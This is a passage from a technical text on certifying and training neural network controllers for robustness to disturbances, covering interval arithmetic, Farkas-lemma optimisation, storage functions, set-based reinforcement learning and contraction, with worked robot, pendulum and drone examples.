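Verification studies can also exclude impossible disturbances when the input is an image. These studies often allow every pixel to change independently by up to a fixed amount. *Testing Between the Test Cases* explains that an amount large enough to turn a daytime image into a night-time one also allows images that no camera could produce. The study instead blends a clear image with one of the same view in fog, at night or in low sun, in any proportion. This smaller class still contains cases that ordinary tests miss. For one network, the captured conditions all looked safe, but the worst case was at an intermediate blend.

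## Designing and training controllers for a larger certified range

Engineers can also change the controller itself. The certified radius rises if the new controller tolerates larger disturbances or is merely easier to analyse. In the three-step drift example, the network corrects half the drift at each step. The table shows the results for other fractions.

| Share of drift corrected | True radius (m per step) | Certified by interval arithmetic |
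|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.25 | 0.414 | 0.211 |
| 0.5 | 0.564 | 0.139 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.029 |

Interval arithmetic does not account for the command opposing the drift, so every correction enlarges the enclosure it computes. Training the network to maximise this certified radius would therefore produce a controller that does nothing. The certified radius would rise from 0.139 to 0.300, but the true radius would fall by almost half.

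Measuring the breaking radius before and after training helps detect this. A good search would find that the breaking radius fell from 0.564 to 0.300. If the new certified radius exceeds the old breaking radius, the new controller definitely tolerates more, because the old one fails at a disturbance that the new one provably withstands. Between these two cases, the comparison is only evidence. A higher breaking radius may mean that the same search works less well on the new network, so the engineer should also replay the old violations on the new controller and scale them down if they still cause a failure.

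### Controllers that maximise the tolerated disturbance

The most direct approach is to make the true radius the objective. In their 2025 paper, Ait Si and colleagues choose a controller π with adjustable parameters α by solving

maximise ε over ε ≥ 0 and α, such that every run from x with disturbances of size at most ε satisfies ψ.

They reformulate this problem exactly for a linear plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + d(k), a linear controller u(k) = α₁x(k) + α₂ and a specification that gives the state a polytope to be in at each step. The difficulty is the phrase "every run", which stands for infinitely many disturbance sequences. Farkas' lemma removes it. According to this lemma, the inequalities Ey ≤ F hold for every y with Ay ≤ b exactly when some matrix P without negative entries satisfies PA = E and Pb ≤ F (provided that some y satisfies Ay ≤ b). The problem becomes

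maximise ε subject to P ≥ 0, P·A_b = E(α₁), ε·P·B_b ≤ F(x, α₁, α₂).

A_b and B_b describe all disturbance sequences of size 1, E contains their effect on each face of each polytope, and F contains the slack that the undisturbed run leaves. For a fixed controller, this gives the same radius as the exact formula for linear loops. When α₁ is unknown, the constraints contain products and powers of unknowns, so the problem isn't convex, and the interior-point solver that Ait Si and colleagues use may stop at a local optimum. Even then, the radius is valid for the controller that the solver returns.

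Their example is a robot that moves in a plane according to x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + d(k). It starts at (0, 0.2), must be in a first region at step 2 and in a second region from step 4 to step 6, and must never leave a larger area. The best linear controller they found tolerates disturbances of up to 0.0686 in each coordinate. (Its printed parameters are rounded, and with them the formula gives only 0.064.)

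Their 2026 paper adds the size of the commands, which it calls effort, to the objective. The objective becomes w₁μ − w₂ε, where μ is now the tolerated disturbance, ε is the largest command in any coordinate, and the engineer chooses the weights w₁ and w₂. The paper also considers open-loop controllers, which fix all commands in advance. The table gives the robot's results, with one nonlinear controller added for comparison.

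| Controller | Tolerated disturbance | Largest command |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, least effort | 0 | 0.25 |
| Open loop, most tolerant | 0.0458 | 0.39 |
| Linear, weights 0.5 and 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.559 |
| Linear, most tolerant | 0.0686 | 1.001 |
| Nonlinear, with waypoints | 0.275 | 0.85 |

Tolerating a 23% smaller disturbance thus reduces the largest command by 44%. The open-loop limit is 0.275/6, because the second region is 0.55 high, which leaves 0.275 on either side of its centre, and six uncorrected disturbances can add up by step 6.

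The last row shows how much the restriction to linear controllers matters. Suppose the robot steers to (−0.3, 0.35), (0, 0.925), (0.575, 1.2) and (1.15, 1.475) in turn, then stays at the last point. Each command cancels all earlier disturbances, so the robot misses each waypoint only by the latest disturbance. This controller tolerates disturbances up to 0.275, and no controller can tolerate more, since a single larger disturbance can push the robot out of the second region. At this bound, the areas the robot can reach around the waypoints don't overlap, so its position alone determines where it should go next, and a ReLU network can implement the rule.

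The controllers in the two papers are linear rules, quadratic polynomials and fixed command sequences, not neural networks. The general method would allow a network, but it is only approximate. For nonlinear plants or controllers, Ait Si and colleagues draw M random disturbance sequences of size 1, then find the largest factor that can scale them all without a violation. In one example, a car with a linear controller must reach a small range of distance and speed behind another car after three steps, and a second range after four.

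| Sampled sequences | Radius found | Bound on the share of random sequences that fail (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.039 | 85.1% |
| 100 | 0.0367 | 20.2% |
| 500 | 0.0305 | 4.6% |

None of these radii is certified, because even with 500 samples, up to 4.6% of random sequences may break the specification. With 100 samples, some of the simulated runs miss the second target. The radius falls as the number of samples grows because each new sequence adds a constraint. For a quadratic controller with 100 samples, the radius is 0.078 in the text of both papers but 0.045 in a figure caption, so it is unclear how much the quadratic controller improves on the linear one.

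### Training the controller and its proof together

For neural networks, an alternative is to build the proof into training. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (2024) alternates between adjusting the network to earn more reward and replacing it with a nearby network that has a certified disk margin. With this margin, the loop stays stable even if the strength and timing of its signals deviate at the same time, within certain limits. The engineer chooses the margin in advance.

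Junnarkar and colleagues train a pendulum's controller together with a storage function V, the auxiliary function from earlier sections. Like an energy, V is zero at the balance point and positive elsewhere. A region consists of all states where V is at most some level ρ. To show that the pendulum is stable there, the proof must establish that, from every state in the region and under every allowed uncertainty, the next time step keeps the pendulum in the region and does not increase V.

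Training starts from a controller and a quadratic V that come from matrix inequalities, then repeats these steps:

1. Draw random states and uncertainties, and use gradients to search for the points that violate the two conditions most.
2. Adjust the controller and V to reduce the violations, both at the random points and at the counterexamples.
3. Lower V at selected states around the original region, so that the region grows to include them.
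4. When the search has found no violation for several rounds, simulate runs from a larger box and extend the training area to cover those that return to the balance point.

Training stops when the area no longer grows. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks the result, with bisection on ρ.

The table gives the results for the pendulum with a 25% uncertainty in motor torque, including the two areas from the previous section.

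| Proof method and training | Certified area (rad·rad/s) | Total time (min) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities, no training | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, no training | 6.0 | 21 |
| α,β-CROWN, only V trained | 7.1 | 106 |
| α,β-CROWN, V and controller trained | 8.1 | 115 |

The first three rows concern the same controller, so the increase from 0.80 to 7.1 comes entirely from better analysis. Only the increase from 7.1 to 8.1 can reflect a more tolerant controller, and it may instead come from a network that is easier to verify. Junnarkar and colleagues publish no failing runs for this experiment. Simulating both controllers from states outside the certified regions, with different motor strengths, would help show whether the second controller is more tolerant.

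A pendulum state counts toward these areas as certified if at least one setting of the controller's two-number internal memory puts the combined state in the region. The guarantee holds only if the controller starts with such a setting. Junnarkar and colleagues also estimate the box around each region by sampling and add a small margin. If the region extends beyond that box, the verifier does not check the part outside.

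### From a certified region to a radius over unlimited time

The experiment enlarges the certified region while holding the uncertainty at 25%. To obtain a certified radius, an engineer would instead fix the starting states and bisect on the uncertainty. For example, the pendulum could be required to recover from rest anywhere within 30 degrees of upright. At each candidate uncertainty, the engineer would look for a storage function whose region contains all these states and check it with α,β-CROWN.

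No controller can tolerate an uncertainty above 51% in the motor's torque. At 30 degrees, gravity pulls on the 0.15 kg pendulum with a torque of 0.368 Nm. If the motor delivers less than 49% of its commanded torque, even the full command of 0.75 Nm can't hold the pendulum. A certified radius of 45% would therefore leave little room for improvement.

Such a radius would hold for unlimited time, because if every state in the region leads to another state in the region, a system that starts there never leaves. A reachability tool's proof, but not this one, ends at its horizon. In the drift example, a drone within 1 m of its line is at most 0.5 + ε from it after the next step, so a single check shows that it stays within 1 m forever if gusts are at most 0.5 m. This is also the true limit for unlimited time, slightly below the 0.507 m limit for six steps.

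This approach requires finding a suitable storage function. A specification such as "reach the goal at exactly six seconds" needs a different kind of proof, because proving that the system stays in a region forever does not prove that it reaches the goal at a given time.

### Training on sets

Reachability tools remain the usual choice for such tasks, and training can make the analysis easier. The navigation benchmark in the 2026 competition tests this. A robot starts at rest near (3, 3), must avoid a square obstacle between (1, 1) and (2, 2), and must be in a goal region around the origin after six seconds. Sasaki and colleagues compare two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the other with updates that each used a set of possible states instead of a single state.

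| Tool | Standard network | Network trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified, 411.6 s | verified, 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | verified, 134.9 s | verified, 22.5 s |
| JuliaReach | not verified | verified, 7.6 s |
| immrax | – | verified, 32.6 s |

CORA could verify the standard network only by recursively splitting the initial set, and CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the standard network but only 25 for the second one. Both tools also proved the standard network safe, so the difference in time shows only that the second network is easier to analyse. The benchmark includes no disturbances and reports no radius, so it does not show that the second network withstands larger disturbances.

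Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain how this kind of training works. They assume that each sensor reading may be wrong by up to ε. At each step, they enclose all possible readings in a zonotope and pass it through the network to get a set of possible actions. A second network, the critic, estimates the future reward and learns by minimising

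½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln D,

where c is the centre of its output set, y is the target value, D is the set's diameter and η is a weight. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalises spread. The controller learns in a similar way, by increasing the estimated reward while shrinking the set of actions. A smaller set of actions means that wrong readings change the command less, and it also reduces the error that accumulates in the enclosure.

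This made controllers verifiable for sensor errors up to nine times larger than with standard reinforcement learning. The improvement appeared with several verification tools, so it does not depend on one tool's approximations. However, the larger certified radii do not by themselves show how much more error the controllers could actually withstand.

### Training for contraction

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) aim for contraction, which means that any two runs of the closed loop approach each other exponentially. If one of them is the planned flight path, a drone that starts away from the path converges to it. They train two networks, one for the controller and one for a metric that defines the distance between states.

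Contraction holds when a certain state-dependent matrix has no direction of growth. CROWN bounds every entry of this matrix over a region, and the training loss measures how far the worst matrix within those bounds violates the condition. A loss of zero certifies the region, so no separate verification is necessary. For a drone with ten state variables, checking every combination of extreme entries would take 2^100 calculations. A theorem from 1994 reduces this to 2^10, or 1,024, which a graphics processor can run in parallel.

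The way the condition is written also matters, because CROWN and interval arithmetic can lose the dependence between repeated occurrences of the same variable. In a one-dimensional example, the usual formula gives a computed upper bound of 1.5, which is too high for a proof. An algebraically equivalent formula that combines terms before multiplying gives a bound of 0, which is just low enough.

Training took 644 seconds and certified a region that includes speeds of up to 5 in each direction, roll and pitch angles of up to 22.5 degrees, and thrust within a third of the drone's weight. The experiment includes no disturbance, but a standard argument turns its constants into a radius. Runs converge at a rate of c = 0.1, and the metric satisfies aI ≤ M ≤ bI with a = 1 and b = 50. A disturbance of size w, measured as a rate of change of the state, adds at most √b·w per second to the distance,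 while contraction removes c times the distance. A drone that starts on its path therefore never strays more than

√(b/a) · w/c ≈ 71w

from it. Around a level hover, the certified region extends only 0.39 radians in roll and pitch, so the argument covers disturbances of up to about 0.0056. In SI units, that is an acceleration of 0.0056 m/s², far less than a light breeze would cause. The true limit is probably much higher, since the calculation uses the worst values of the metric everywhere.

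The certificate also does not prove that the drone stays in the certified region, and it does not limit the commands. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave both gaps to future work. In their simulations, some runs left the region but returned and converged. They suggest that the overestimation in the bounds may have made the closed loop more robust than they can certify.

### What the controller may lose

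Training a controller to be easier to certify can make it perform worse at its ordinary task. The penalty on spread is smallest for a network that ignores its sensors, and only the accuracy and reward terms keep training from producing one. A higher weight on the penalty gives smaller enclosures but weaker reactions, which can leave the drone further off course in ordinary wind. Designing for the largest tolerated disturbance instead requires large commands, as with the robot. In both cases, the certified radius should appear next to a measure of ordinary performance, such as tracking error or energy use.

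Training can also adapt a network to one tool's approximations. The proof remains valid, since a sound enclosure is valid for any network, but training may avoid useful behaviour that the tool handles badly. In the drift example, interval arithmetic favours no correction at all, while a tool that tracks the link between drift and command would favour the full correction, with a radius of 1 m per step. Checking the trained network with a second tool shows whether the improvement depends on the first tool's approximations. It can also expose a programming error in the first tool that the optimiser has exploited.
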